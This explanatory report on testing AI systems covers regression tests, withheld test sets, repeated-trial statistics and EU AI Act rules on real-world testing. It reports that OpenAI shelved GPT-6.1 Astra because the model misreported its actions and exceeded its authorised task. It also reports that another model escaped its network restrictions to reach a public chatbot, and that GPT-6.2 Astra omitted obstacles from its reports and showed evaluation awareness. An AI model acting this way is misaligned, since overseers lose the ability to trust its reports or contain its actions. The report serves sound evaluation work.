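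Rerunning a test once is often not enough to reproduce an old failure. If the failure occurs in one run out of five under the same conditions, a single rerun will miss it 80% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

When a team adds a test, it should also run the old version of the model through it, or it won't know whether a poor score is a new fault or an old one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both list a test called Blocker Deception, which isn't among the headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests.) Keeping old tests makes comparison easier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, repeats several tests from the original card, including one of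 whether the model respects warnings.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) from earlier test periods and ran new automated attacks. The old jailbreaks can show whether a known weakness has returned, and the new attacks can find unknown ones. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Zvi says this only partly solved the problem.

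Passing a regression set is a reason to start the full count of trials again, and doesn't replace it.

### Training on the test conditions

Developers should train their model on the conditions in which it failed, but those conditions then lose most of their value as a test. The truck's new network may brake correctly at the four barriers it was trained on and still fail at a fifth.

DoD deals with this by keeping two sets of test data. Developers and testers share one set and can use it to find and repair faults. The testers withhold the other set, which shares no examples with the first or with the training data. The withheld set includes unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs, and should grow over time. On a track, the tester can do something similar by publishing the ranges of speed, load and surface but choosing the actual values at random on the day of the test.

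Even a secret test set gives weaker evidence with repeated use. Suppose a team submits ten retrained networks in turn, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and the assessor requires 59 runs without a failure. Each network has only a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 39% if their results are independent. The assessor therefore needs to know how many earlier attempts there were. After several, she should demand more runs or test under conditions not used for any previous version.

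### OpenAI's refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model failed to disclose accurately what it had done in some internal tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name.

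According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved by becoming less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Averaging the measures of persistence and unauthorised actions might have hidden the problem. Human approval would also have been a weak remedy for this model, because a person who relies on an agent's account of its work can't judge the work properly if the account is false.

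OpenAI went on releasing other models. It lists release dates of 29 September for GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training because of a separate incident on 20 September, in which a different model got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. An automatic stop would have ended the run much sooner.

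It is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its actions, which is a similar fault, though leaving out an obstacle may be less serious. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so its scores are weaker evidence than GPT-6 Astra's similar scores were. If OpenAI had published its pass criteria before the tests, outsiders could check whether it had applied the same ones to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

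In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. The case for an outside decision is strong, because the developer loses revenue if it withholds a model, while other people bear much of the risk if it releases one. An outside assessor would still need the records listed above, and the developer holds most of them.

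### What the law requires before live use

The rules depend on the product and the place. Driverless cars come under the global regulation adopted in June 2026, while the December 2025 guidance for industrial plants is only advice. DoD's own programmes must follow its manual.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers testing in real-world conditions but exempts most other testing before a product reaches the market. Article 60 allows developers of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to run real-world tests before release. They must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval, which in many cases they can assume if it doesn't reply within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw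 at any time. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

Requiring decisions to be reversible rules out some extreme conditions. A developer can undo a wrong ranking of job applicants, but not a burst water main, so tests that might burst one belong on an isolated rig.

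The EU amended the Act in 2026, after the European Commission had proposed extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, with a separate route for vehicles and aircraft. Teams with such products should check the amended text before planning a real-world test. The Act as adopted requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, and to have them reassessed after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that its developer specified and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one.
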